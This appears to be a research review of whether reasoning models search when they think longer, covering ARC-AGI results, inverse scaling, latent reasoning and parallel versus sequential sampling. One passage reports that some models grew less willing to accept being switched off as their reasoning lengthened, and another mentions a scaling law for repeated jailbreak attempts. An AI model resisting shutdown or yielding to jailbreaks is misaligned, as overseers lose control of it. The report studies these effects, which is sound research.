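| Curves are a moderate clue | 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |
| Non-search often rises | 80% | 70% | 53% | 40% |
| Search is often flat | 30% | 40% | 43% | 54% |

The first row roughly matches the assumption that a rising curve proves search and a flat one proves heuristics. The third row applies when the problems have long solutions and the system can run for longer, as with prefix sums. Serial procedures then also gain from extra time, so a rising curve is almost no evidence of search. In the last row, a rising curve makes search slightly less likely. This is plausible because MuZero, using its learned model, improved with more search on only two of seven tasks (about 29%).

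The conclusion also depends on the tester's prior. If the tester initially expects one system in ten to search, then under the second row's assumptions a rising curve raises the probability that the tested system searches to only 18%.

A second test can add much more evidence. Suppose a system has a rising curve and, under the third row's assumptions, a 53% chance of using search. Suppose it also slows down sharply when it gets more options, as 70% of searchers but only 10% of other systems do. The odds of search go up sevenfold, and its probability rises to 89%. This calculation treats the two tests as independent, which they may not be. The non-searchers with rising curves include accumulators, which also tend to slow down with more options because noise has more chances to favour a wrong one. If 30% of the non-searchers with rising curves slow down sharply, the chance of search is only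 73%.

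## Are reasoning models searching when longer thinking improves their answers?

People have most publicly inferred that a model is searching from its rising returns to compute in the case of OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. OpenAI keeps the workings of both private, so outsiders had little evidence beyond scores and compute.

### How outsiders concluded that o1 and o3 search

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which includes two graphs of the model's accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high school students. Accuracy rises with training compute in one graph and with test-time compute in the other, with compute on a logarithmic scale in both. OpenAI credits large-scale reinforcement learning, through which the model learned to correct its mistakes and "try a different approach when the current one isn't working". The announcement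 does not mention a search program.

A day later, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, published *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC-AGI puzzles ask the solver to work out a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize noted that o1's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and that any brute-force search gives a similar curve. It compared o1 with an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt, who had GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and tested them against the puzzle's examples. Greenblatt scored 43%, and his accuracy also rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of programs. ARC Prize speculated that OpenAI was applying search or backtracking to o1's reasoning while it answered.

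Greenblatt's method generates complete programs and checks them, so a similar curve from a reasoning model is at most a reason to suspect that it also generates and checks answers. It is hardly even that, because the random-draw model from Hex also gives a straight line.

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 on 100 private puzzles. The model solved 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize speculated that o3 searches over possible chains of thought, perhaps much as AlphaZero searches over moves, with another model presumably scoring the candidates. A single puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens, which ARC Prize attributed to the search having to explore an enormous number of paths.

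The published token counts suggest a simpler explanation, which is that o3 made more attempts at each puzzle without making them longer. With 6 samples per puzzle, it used 33.5 million tokens on the 100 puzzles, or about 56,000 per sample. With 1,024 samples per puzzle, it used 5.7 billion, or 57 million per puzzle, which is still about 56,000 per sample. Each attempt may have been one long chain of thought or a search of fixed size. We can't tell which from the curve, because only the number of attempts changed.

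By January 2025 ARC Prize had changed its view of o1. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) labels o1 "no search" and the o3 preview "search + sampling", and gives these figures for the same private puzzles:

| System | ARC Prize's label | Average tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, low effort | no search | 7,000 | 20.5% |
| o1, medium effort | no search | 13,000 | 31% |
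| o1, high effort | no search | 22,000 | 35% |
| o3 preview, 6 samples | search + sampling | 335,000 | 75.7% |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | search + sampling | 57 million | 87.5% |

From low to high effort, o1 gained about 9 percentage points per doubling of tokens, while the o3 preview gained about 1.6. By these labels, the system that searches has the flatter curve, though the comparison is rough because o3 had less room to improve and o1's top two settings differ by only four puzzles.

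The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* reports that Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said the o-series models are still "just" large language models and attributed o3's advantage over o1 to more reinforcement learning. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's graph of the two models' AIME scores probably also plots training compute. On this account, the improvement from o1 to o3 reflects a difference in training, so it doesn't show the returns to inference-time compute.

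ARC Prize still found the jump hard to explain. It tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in 2025, which differed from the preview. At medium effort, the model scored about twice the 30% at which systems with a single chain of thought had clustered. ARC Prize suggested better sampling as one possible cause and again called this speculative.

The AI newsletter Interconnects first guessed that o1 looked one step ahead as it answered, with a verifier scoring each possible reasoning step. Its *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) later argued the opposite and showed how OpenAI could have produced its graph of o1's accuracy against test-time compute without any search. OpenAI could have asked a model the same questions many times, grouped the answers by the number of tokens they happened to use, and plotted each group's accuracy.

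DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, released in January 2025, show that a model can get results like those of o1 at low effort without a search program. On the same puzzles, R1 scored 15.8% and R1-Zero, which learned its reasoning through reinforcement learning alone, scored 14%, not far below o1's 20.5%. ARC Prize labels both DeepSeek models "no search".

This episode confused two places where a search could happen. A program around the model could run it on many partial chains of thought and choose between them, as Leela's tree search does with its network. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, January 2026) names explicit refinement loops for each puzzle as the theme of the previous year's work, so the outer process in those systems is visible. The model could also search within a single chain of thought, by writing down an approach, seeing it fail and trying another. McAleese's description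 is evidence only against an outer program. The introduction to Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* says that o1 uses backtracking, which would be part of a search inside the chain.

### Controlling how long a model thinks

To test whether longer thinking helps, experimenters need a way to change its length. Developers often offer an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, and some models also accept a maximum number of reasoning tokens. Someone running an open model can skip the reasoning by prefilling an empty reasoning section, or extend it by blocking the marker that ends it.

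Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used most of these methods on nine models in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. They chose effort settings for OpenAI's models and wrote a token budget into the prompt for Anthropic's Claude and the open models. The models wrote more when given larger budgets, but the correlation was modest, so the researchers plotted accuracy against the number of tokens the models actually wrote.

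An effort setting is a less precise control than the number of nodes in a tree search, because users don't know everything it changes. The Decoder reports that the released o3 often used more tokens on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at high effort than at medium without getting better results. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, saw no reason to use the low setting if accuracy matters, and ARC Prize recommended medium as the default. These reports suggest that accuracy rises with effort and then flattens.

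Comparing the long and short answers that a model writes of its own accord is easier, but it confounds length with difficulty. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and the model writes short answers to 80% of the easy problems and 20% of the hard ones, and long answers to the rest. On easy problems, its short answers are right 90% of the time and its long ones 95%. On hard problems, its short answers are right 30% of the time and its long ones 40%. Long answers are more accurate on both kinds of problem, but over the whole test they are right only 51% of the time, compared with 78% for short answers, because most of the long answers are to hard problems.

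Gema and colleagues dealt with this in a second experiment. They sampled five answers to each question without mentioning a budget and ranked the five by length. They then grouped the answers by rank, so that every group contained the same questions, and compared the groups.

Attempts at the same question can still differ from one another. A model that makes an early mistake may run into a contradiction and write thousands of tokens trying to resolve it, and in that case the mistake caused the length rather than the reverse. The same problem arose with the chess players who chose how long to think. Setting a budget in advance avoids it, so the prompted budgets are better evidence about the effect of thinking time, even though the models followed them loosely.

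### When longer thinking makes answers worse

Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which more reasoning hurts performance. Standard arithmetic benchmarks showed no such effect, so they built their own tasks. They classed a curve as rising or falling if accuracy changed by more than 2% and the confidence intervals did not overlap, as noisy if it changed by more than 2% but the intervals overlapped, and as flat if it changed by less than 2%. For one task, which asks for a number, they used a threshold of 0.05 in the typical error instead.

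Curves pass these thresholds more easily on larger tests. With 2,500 questions and an accuracy near 90%, each 95% interval extends about 1.2 points either way, so a change of 2.4 points is enough. One of the tasks has only 200 puzzles. At 50% accuracy, a change there would need to reach about 14 points, or 8 if the three repeated runs of each puzzle count as independent, so a real gain of 5 points would be classified as noise.

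In the simplest task, Gema and colleagues asked models how many items a prompt mentions, such as an apple and an orange. The answer is always two, but the prompts also included up to five distractors, either statements about probability or snippets of Python code. Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect without reasoning, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90% with probability distractors and to about 80% with code. On questions with five probability distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. OpenAI's o3 held steady with probability distractors and improved with longer reasoning on code, though from a lower level.

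In their reasoning, the models tried to use every piece of information in the prompt. They often considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractors. So a model can consider several candidate answers and still end on a worse one.

A variant made the counting question look like a famous puzzle. One prompt describes a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two of them share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Many models recognised the birthday paradox and started working through its solution. o3 did better when more distractors made the paradox harder to recognise. These results don't fit the simple picture from the start of this report, in which a heuristic gives its answer at once and more time doesn't help. Here the heuristic selects a long procedure, and the model uses its compute to carry it out.

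In the task with a numerical answer, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study correlated with the true grades at 0.73, far more than sleep or stress. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on hours of study. With longer reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing it 8 or 16 students with their real grades largely fixed this. MuZero had a similar problem in Ms. Pacman, where more search helped only when it could use an accurate model of the game.

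The 200 puzzles were logic grids, in which the solver works out, for example, who lives in which house. The largest grids have 64 cells, so at about 100 tokens per deduction a direct solution takes about 6,400 tokens, well within the 16,000-token limit. As the prompted budget grew, Claude Opus 4 improved, then got worse, then recovered, while o3's changes were mostly within the noise. When the models chose their own length, the longer answers were consistently worse.

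The shortest answers worked through the clues systematically, while the longest tried one arrangement after another and kept doubting earlier deductions. Trying an arrangement, following it to a contradiction and dropping it is a form of search, so on these puzzles the answers that looked most like search did worst. This is probably because models started guessing when their deductions had gone wrong, but the result still counts against treating search and rising returns as the same thing.

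Longer thinking also changed some models' answers to questions with no right or wrong answer. One question was whether the model would accept being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% with the most, while o3's rate rose from 72% to 76% and R1's barely changed. All nine models are from 2025 or earlier, so the particular failures may not carry over to current ones.

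### Thinking as a learned action

Longer thinking can also be useful without any search or look-ahead, and there is a proof of this for a simple kind of learner. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) added a thought state τ to the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent in state s chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The agent can change τ through thought actions, which earn no reward and leave the world unchanged. They only change which behaviour the agent will follow from then on. In a language model, the thought state is the reasoning written so far, and each new token of reasoning is a thought action.

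Let v(s, τ) be the total reward the agent expects from state s with thought state τ. Rewards shrink by a factor γ, slightly below 1, with every step of delay. During learning, the agent compares its options. The value of an ordinary action a is its immediate reward plus what follows,

r(s, a) + γ v(s′, τ),

where s′ is the state it leads to. The value of thinking is

γ v(s, τ′),

where τ′ is the new thought state. Hanna and Corrado prove that if the learner switches from acting to thinking, then v(s, τ′) must be greater than v(s, τ). In other words, the agent already behaves better in the new thought state than in the old one, and thinking gives it access to that behaviour.

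One of their examples is a corridor with a reward at the right-hand end. The agent walks left in thought state 0 and right in thought state 1. Let γ be 0.9 and suppose the agent is five moves from a reward of 1. In thought state 1, the reward is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, because the agent will collect it on its fifth move. In thought state 0, one step to the right is worth nothing, because the agent would then turn around. Switching to thought state 1 delays the reward by one step and is worth 0.9 × 0.66, or 0.59, so the agent learns to think before it walks, without predicting where any of its moves will lead.

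With enough training, the agent also learns to walk right in thought state 0. Acting immediately is then worth 0.66 and thinking only 0.59, so the agent stops thinking. The best possible agent in this model never thinks, because thinking only delays the reward. Thinking helps while the agent's immediate reactions are worse than something else it already knows how to do.

The important result for reasoning models is that when the agent learns to think for several steps in a row, each step leads to a thought state with a higher value than the last. An experimenter who stopped this agent after one, two or three steps would see its performance rise with each step, even though it compares no plans and predicts no outcomes. The proof shows that reinforcement learning can produce useful thinking without search, but reasoning models may still search, because a thought state could contain a written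 search tree. The proof also assumes that the learner knows the value of every state exactly, whereas real training only estimates these values.

To test whether language models meet the condition, Hanna and Corrado had eleven open models add five four-digit numbers, with and without the correct intermediate sums in the prompt. Accuracy rose from 5% to 96% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0% to 49% for Llama-2-7B, and by a large margin for every other model. With the sums supplied, the models had only one addition left to do. The test therefore measures how much a good thought state helps, but not whether the models would have written it themselves. The added text is a calculation, with no alternatives to choose between.

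They also trained an agent in a small grid world with no language. It learned to walk to the lower right corner after the signal A and to the upper left corner after the signal B. They then let it produce these signals itself and gave it a new task, to visit both corners in order. The agent learned to output A, walk, output B and walk again, so its thinking served to switch between two behaviors it had already learned. It learned the task much faster than a copy that could not produce the signals, and agents without the earlier training never learned it.

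### A model that changes its mind without words

Some models do their extra thinking in activations instead of text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies one of them, the 3.5-billion-parameter Huginn. It passes a question through two layers, then through the same four layers up to 30 times, then through two final layers that produce the answer. Because the number of repetitions varied during training, the final layers can produce an answer after any of them. This makes Huginn easier to follow than the Sokoban network, whose plans researchers had to read with probes.

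Cui and Ye gave the model 260 questions with four possible answers each, shuffled the answers 25 times, and recorded the probability of every answer after each repetition. The probabilities were almost even at first. Then one answer became the most probable, usually the one closest in meaning to the question, and the model either settled on it or switched to another. On a question about classifying starfish, it first favoured "fish" and then changed to "echinoderm".

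A reversal occurred when one answer led for at least three repetitions, another later led for at least three, and the model ended on the later one. This happened in 32% of cases. In 72% of the reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. In 52%, the new answer was correct.

Cui and Ye report 34% higher accuracy in cases with a reversal than in the rest, but don't say whether they mean percentage points. Since a reversal ends on the new answer, accuracy in those cases should be about 52%. A 34-point difference would mean 18% accuracy in the other cases, which is worse than guessing among four options. They more likely mean a relative difference, which would mean about 39% accuracy in the other cases. Either way, the two groups contain different questions, so the comparison does not show how much the reversals themselves helped. It is also unclear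 how often, if ever, the model abandoned a right answer, because the list of abandoned answers contains only wrong options.

Cui and Ye call the process search, partly because it depends on how difficult the question is. The probabilities settled sooner when the wrong options were implausible. According to the abstract, this made the exploratory phase 54% shorter, but according to the main text, harder questions took 54% more repetitions, which would make the phase only 35% shorter for easy ones. When none of the options was right, the model never settled in 30 repetitions.

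These results also fit a process that accumulates evidence, if slower evidence sometimes overturns a quick first impression. They give no sign that the model worked out the consequences of choosing an answer. The reversals are good evidence that the later repetitions change the answer rather than just adding confidence to the first guess, but they are weak evidence of search as this report defines it.

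*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) gives some evidence about how far ahead a language model has settled what it will write. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn had two small models write 60 guesses at the heights of random adults, and predicted later guesses from the activations at earlier ones. The predictions were best for the next number and far worse for numbers further ahead. Predictions of a number eight tokens ahead improved greatly as the models wrote more, until the activations explained about 80% of the variation for one model and nearly all of it for the other. Each fit used only 69 sequences and thousands of activations, so overfitting may account for part of the improvement.

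If reasoning models behave the same way, the start of a long chain of thought does not fix its conclusion, and the model becomes more committed to one as it writes more. But neither of these models writes long reasoning, and guessing heights doesn't require any.

### Which written traces show search

The kinds of passage described so far support different conclusions about whether a chain of thought contains search, because the model does different things in them.

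| What the model writes | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|
| Partial sums or running counts | Calculation |
| The same result worked out again, then kept or corrected | Checking |
| Reasons for and against answers it was given | Weighing evidence |
| The standard solution to a problem it recognises | A heuristic, however long the solution |
| An approach abandoned on reaching a contradiction, then another tried | Search, if the contradiction is why it switched |
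| Several options followed to their outcomes and compared | Search |

The logic grids provide examples of abandoned approaches, and the chess model that Schultz and colleagues trained to write out search trees is the clearest case of comparing outcomes. Checking an answer can mean repeating the same procedure, as when a person adds a column of figures twice. It is easy to mistake for search because it may also change the model's answer.

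The wording of a reasoning trace is weak evidence that a model is searching. Interconnects reports that a language model produced phrases such as "wait, let me check that" several times in one answer after its developers ran reinforcement learning for much longer than was useful. A reader commenting on the article suggested that developers could also produce misleading traces by running a search during training, then writing up the results as single chains that begin with a worse answer and turn "naturally" to a better one. A model trained on these chains would learn to write the turn. It might be searching, or it might only have learned that good answers tend to come after bad ones.

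An experimenter can edit a reasoning trace to test whether a model switches plans because the first one failed. Suppose the model tries plan A, finds that it fails and moves on to plan B. If the experimenter changes the problem so that plan A succeeds, a model that is searching should stay with plan A, while one that has only learned the pattern of switching may still abandon it.

Extra tokens might also help whatever their content, since each one gives the model more computation. Replacing the reasoning with the same number of filler tokens, such as dots, would separate this effect from that of the content. Gould and colleagues ran a similar test by repeating the question, which helped some models but not others. Some of the gain from longer thinking may therefore come from computation that never appears in the text, and a reader can't tell from the trace whether that computation is search.

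OpenAI published a few examples of o1's reasoning traces but otherwise showed users only a summary written by the model. A summary can omit abandoned approaches, which are the passages that would show search.

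## Do gains from parallel samples show the same thing as gains from longer reasoning?

The o3 preview improved on ARC-AGI puzzles by making more attempts at each one, whereas o1 improved by writing longer attempts. The two kinds of gain can look identical on a returns curve. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a small model to reason for a requested number of tokens, and its accuracy in mathematics rose linearly with the logarithm of that number. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) got the same kind of line from a model that only made more attempts. But parallel attempts can't use what the others have found, so the two lines may have different causes.

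### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p each time it tries, the attempts are independent, and a perfect checker recognises a right answer. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds, known as pass@k, is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.2, the chance of at least one success is 83% with eight attempts and 99% with twenty. The random-number model of Hex improves similarly, by drawing independently and keeping the best draw.

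Most questions have no checker, and a common substitute is a vote, which returns the most frequent answer. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time. If its wrong answers are spread over six alternatives at 10% each, a vote over many attempts will almost always be right. If its wrong answers are all the same, a vote of three is right 35% of the time and a vote of 25 only 15%.

Neither kind of gain requires the model to search, or even to reason. For example, a table could store ten answers to each question, one of them right, and a program could pick entries at random. One pick is right 10% of the time. With a perfect checker, 8 picks reach 57% and 44 picks reach 99%, though the table does no more work on the last pick than on the first. The sampler and checker together perform a search, while the table only supplies the candidates. Voting would also raise accuracy, without a checker, if the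 table held three copies of the right answer and seven different wrong ones.

The checker matters a lot in practice. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 60.6% of 500 competition mathematics problems with one attempt and 72.0% with a vote over 256 attempts, but at least one of the 256 attempts was right on 97.2%. So on about a quarter of the problems, the model produced the right answer but the vote did not select it.

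*InfoOrgBench* (2026) shows the same thing with a current system. In its tasks, agents organise scattered information into hierarchies. Running GPT-5.6 Terra three times and combining the runs by majority vote raised the mean score by 0.5 points, while combining them by consensus lowered it by 0.2. Using the reference answer to pick the best of the three runs added 4.5 points, so there were better runs among the samples, but neither method could identify them without the reference.

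### Checkers that make mistakes

Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones, and the program returns the first answer the checker accepts. If each attempt is right with probability p = 0.2, the checker accepts 28% of attempts (the 20% that are right and 8% that are wrong), so an accepted answer is right 71% of the time. With eight attempts, the program returns a right answer 66% of the time, instead of the 83% a perfect checker would give, and more attempts can't raise its success rate above 71%.

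Extra attempts can even lower the success rate. Suppose the checker ranks answers by a score, and one attempt in a hundred contains a mistake that earns the top score. The program succeeds only if some attempt is right and none contains that mistake. Its success rate is 77% with 8 attempts, 83% with 16 and 37% with 100. The breadth-first version of MuZero had a similar problem with overestimated actions.

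In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) measured how much imperfect checkers can help with programming tasks. Their program ran each attempt on visible tests and returned one that passed, which they then checked against separate hidden tests. They compared a 7-billion-parameter model given eight attempts with a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family given one.

| Benchmark | 7B model, eight attempts | 32B model, one attempt |
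|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% |

The smaller model was no better at programming on its eighth attempt than on its first. Galanti and his co-authors distinguish several ways to fail when a system samples programs and uses tests to choose one. The model may never write a correct program, the tests may not separate correct programs from incorrect ones, or the selection rule may choose badly. When models had to write their own tests, weak tests were the main problem on BigCodeBench, while on LiveCodeBench the models often failed to write a correct program even after many attempts. If more samples do not improve the results, the cause could therefore be the model, the tests or the selection rule.

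### Why the curves follow power laws

On a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.5, ten attempts all fail about once in a thousand. The average over a benchmark falls much more slowly, because problems differ in difficulty and the hard ones make up most of the remaining failures. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 50% after one attempt, 10% after nine and 1% after 99. This is approximately a power law, in which each tenfold cut in failures takes about ten times as many attempts.

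*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes a power law that Brown and colleagues found in 2024 when they had language models attempt mathematics problems many times. The law applies to −log(pass@k), which nearly equals the failure rate once failures are rare. The paper describes a similar law for jailbreaking, in which someone repeatedly tries to get a model to ignore its safety training.

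*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the power law from the mix of problems. If the share of very hard problems follows a power law as p approaches zero, so does the failure rate at large k. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, obtained the observed growth in two ways, from a mix of easy and difficult problems and from correlated attempts. He stressed that many other models would give the same curve. The slope carries some information about the system. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that it was steeper on a coding benchmark for models with more training compute. But the law itself is not evidence of search, because a table of memorised answers would also follow one if the share of right entries varied suitably from question to question.

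### What reinforcement learning does to the gains

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for right answers, so it should raise p, but its effect at large k is less obvious. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, followed a model through this training. The model's success rate with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, but its success rate with 256 attempts fell. Given enough attempts, the base model had a higher success rate than the trained one.

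Training can raise a model's score on one attempt per problem but lower it on many. Suppose the base model solves every problem with probability 0.1, and training raises this to 0.9 on 60% of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. With one attempt, the trained model scores 54% and the base model 10%. With more attempts, if a problem counts as solved when any attempt is correct, the trained model can never exceed 60%, and the base model passes it at the ninth attempt.

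The curves do not always cross. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that on AIME they crossed for a 7-billion-parameter model but not for a 32-billion-parameter one. On logic puzzles, training widened the set of problems both models could solve. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports gains from reinforcement learning at every k from 8 to 64, but it started from a model already trained on another model's written reasoning, so it does not directly test the claim about base models.

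The AIME results are also hard to interpret at large k because the answers are whole numbers below 1,000. Random guessing would find the right answer within 128 attempts 12% of the time, and a model that had only narrowed the answer to 50 equally likely candidates would find it 92% of the time. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that the advantage from reinforcement learning on AIME shrank from 8.3% at k = 8 to 1.2% at k = 128, and attributes this to the small range of answers. On LiveCodeBench, where nobody can guess a working program, the advantage was still 5% at k = 128. So a base model that catches up on AIME hasn't necessarily solved the problems.

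Qin and colleagues studied whether training can move search into the policy, using CountDown, a game of combining four numbers by basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 6, 9, 9 and 10 make 24, as 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9. There are 1,152 possible sequences of operations, and checking a solution is trivial. They trained a 17-million-parameter transformer on correct solutions only and let it make up to 64 attempts per problem. After further training with reinforcement learning, it solved a little over 40% of new problems on the first attempt, and these were problems that the earlier version could solve within 64 attempts. Further attempts helped much less than before, because the model had stopped producing varied solutions.

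This looks like expert iteration, with the network learning the results of a search done by sampling and the reward. As with the chess networks, this doesn't settle whether the network also searches in its layers.

### One long chain against many short ones

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) proved in *Let Me Think!* that matching one long chain of reasoning can take exponentially many short ones. In their task, the model gets a list of connections between numbered points, a starting point and two possible end points, and has to say which end point connects to the start. Exactly one does, so a random guess is right half the time.

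In the simplest version, the points form two separate paths, and the list gives the connections in random order. Mirtaheri and colleagues assume that each reasoning step can look up the neighbours of one point. For paths of length 20, a chain of 19 steps always finds the answer, while a chain of nine steps or fewer is right exactly 50% of the time. Voting over these short chains doesn't help, because each is no better than guessing. When the researchers tested reasoning models on this task, voting was also ineffective for chains below a minimum length.

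Their stronger theorem adds d junctions. From each junction, a short path and a path twice as long both lead to the next one, and the chain can distinguish them only by following them. When d is large, a chain with a little more than twice as many steps as the shortest route almost always succeeds. A chain with fewer than one and a half times as many does barely better than a coin toss, and its advantage shrinks exponentially with d. The number of these shorter chains needed for a vote to succeed therefore grows exponentially with d.

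Both theorems concern an abstract model of reasoning, and Mirtaheri and colleagues admit that it has no direct theoretical backing as a description of transformers. For transformers, they proved a weaker result that also relies on an unproven assumption from complexity theory. As the graph grows, no polynomial number of constant-length chains can beat guessing, while a single chain of polynomial length solves the problem.

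Experiments with small transformers agree with the theory. The models were trained on graphs with five sections, each with a short path, a long path and a dead end. A chain that guesses at every junction has a one in three chance of taking the short path at the first junction and a one in four chance at each later one, where it can also turn back along the other path. It therefore follows the shortest route once in 768 tries on average. A model trained on shortest routes scored 0.0%, while one trained on complete explorations, including wrong turns, scored 100%. It would take about 1,770 guessing chains to have a 90% chance that at least one finds the route, and each extra section would multiply that number by four.

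They also took a model that had learned from fairly direct routes and trained it further on its own chains that had reached an end point. After four rounds, its accuracy on three-section graphs rose from 21% to 92%. Its chains grew longer and included backtracking, which its original examples had not contained. Unlike Qin and colleagues' model, which had learned to do without extra samples, this one learned to write out more of its exploration.

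### When written search loses

Qin and colleagues trained a second kind of model on each of their games, using written records of depth-first search, which follows one line until it fails and then backs up to try another. These models search in their chains of thought. The researchers compared them with the models that were trained only on correct solutions and made many independent attempts, using the same number of arithmetic operations for each.

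Independent attempts worked better than written search on CountDown, but written search worked better on hard Sudoku puzzles. Part of the difference comes from the training examples. The depth-first search used to generate the CountDown examples solved only 57% of the problems, and the model trained on them copied its habits, including the bad ones. The model trained only on solutions found its own shortcuts, and most of the problems it solved took fewer than ten attempts. If only one of the 1,152 possible sequences were right, ten random picks would find it less than 1% of the time, so this model's proposals were far better than random, even though it didn't compare options before making them.

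Voting barely changed this model's accuracy compared with a single attempt, so the gains on CountDown came from having a checker.

Writing out the search also used tokens on steps the network could do internally. When Qin and colleagues trained a model on search records with one step left out, it did about as well as independent sampling. Reinforcement learning also helped, raising the searching model to nearly 70%, well above the procedure it had learned from.

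The remaining explanation is depth. A CountDown solution takes three operations, while a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 empty cells. A solver that gets each cell right 95% of the time would complete three in a row 86% of the time, but 55 in a row only 6% of the time. If an independent attempt fails on cell 40, the work on the first 39 is lost. When the researchers chained CountDown problems together to make them deeper, the advantage of independent attempts shrank or reversed. Filling in more of the Sudoku cells beforehand narrowed the advantage of written search, although this result was less clear for a smaller model.

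### Answering again

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, studied a different sequential process. They showed a model its own answer to a question and asked it to answer again, for up to eight rounds. In competition mathematics and programming, this generally did worse than collecting the same number of independent answers.

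Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62% of LiveCodeBench questions with one attempt and 78% with the best of eight independent attempts. The selection used all the tests that define a correct program, so the checker was close to perfect. If the model had a 62% chance of solving every question on each attempt, the best of eight would have reached 99.96%. The actual figure was much lower because the model failed some questions on all eight attempts, as the power laws would suggest.

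Gu and colleagues tested several explanations for the weakness of re-answering. One was that independent answers benefit from a vote or a checker, while a sequence returns only its last answer. Applying the same selection to the sequence narrowed the gap in programming but did not close it. Another was that earlier answers clutter the model's input, but adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code made no real difference.

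The researchers did find a lack of exploration. Models that could see their previous answers reasoned less, in some cases for under 2,000 tokens, and their new answers resembled the old ones. On one programming question, Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same program in rounds five, seven and eight. In a smaller model, the researchers found attention heads that copy patterns from earlier text, and these heads were active whether the earlier answers were right or wrong.

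When the models received the errors their programs produced on all the tests, including those normally hidden, re-answering caught up with independent attempts for two of the three models. Answering in sequence can therefore benefit from earlier attempts only if the model gets useful information between them, and the prompt "Please re-answer" provides almost none.

### Why these results fit together

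The studies use the word "sequential" for processes that pass on different things.

| Study | What the later steps receive | Better at the tested budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Mirtaheri and colleagues, graphs | the position reached and the points already visited | one long chain |
| Qin and colleagues, Sudoku | a partly filled board and a record of failed guesses | one long chain |
| Qin and colleagues, CountDown | a record of failed guesses | independent attempts |
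| Gu and colleagues, mathematics and code | earlier answers, mostly without the reasoning | independent attempts |

A chain's position in a graph is useful because a new chain would have to retrace the path to it. A failed guess in CountDown rules out one sequence among many, which helps little when the model finds most of its solutions within ten attempts. An earlier answer helps even less if the model copies it.

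The studies also hold different quantities equal. Mirtaheri and colleagues match the number of tokens, Qin and colleagues match arithmetic operations, and Gu and colleagues match the number of answers. Methods matched on one measure can differ on another. Each new token in a transformer attends to all the earlier ones, so the number of operations includes a part that grows with the square of the chain's length, and one chain of 8,000 tokens takes more operations than eight chains of 1,000. In Gu and colleagues' comparison, the later rounds of re-answering were shorter, so the independent attempts also used more compute.

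The answer depends on how the results are scored, even when the total number of tokens is fixed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long and averages the results over several models.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Any of ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 0.625 | 0.653 |
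| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.417 | 0.606 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.501 | 0.784 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.673 | 0.701 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.657 | 0.720 |

The right-hand column counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, so it assumes a perfect checker, which someone answering exam questions does not have. Splitting the budget is also likely to look better where longer attempts have stopped helping. The model in *ThinkRetrieve* (2026), for example, peaked near 15,000 tokens and then got worse. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget.

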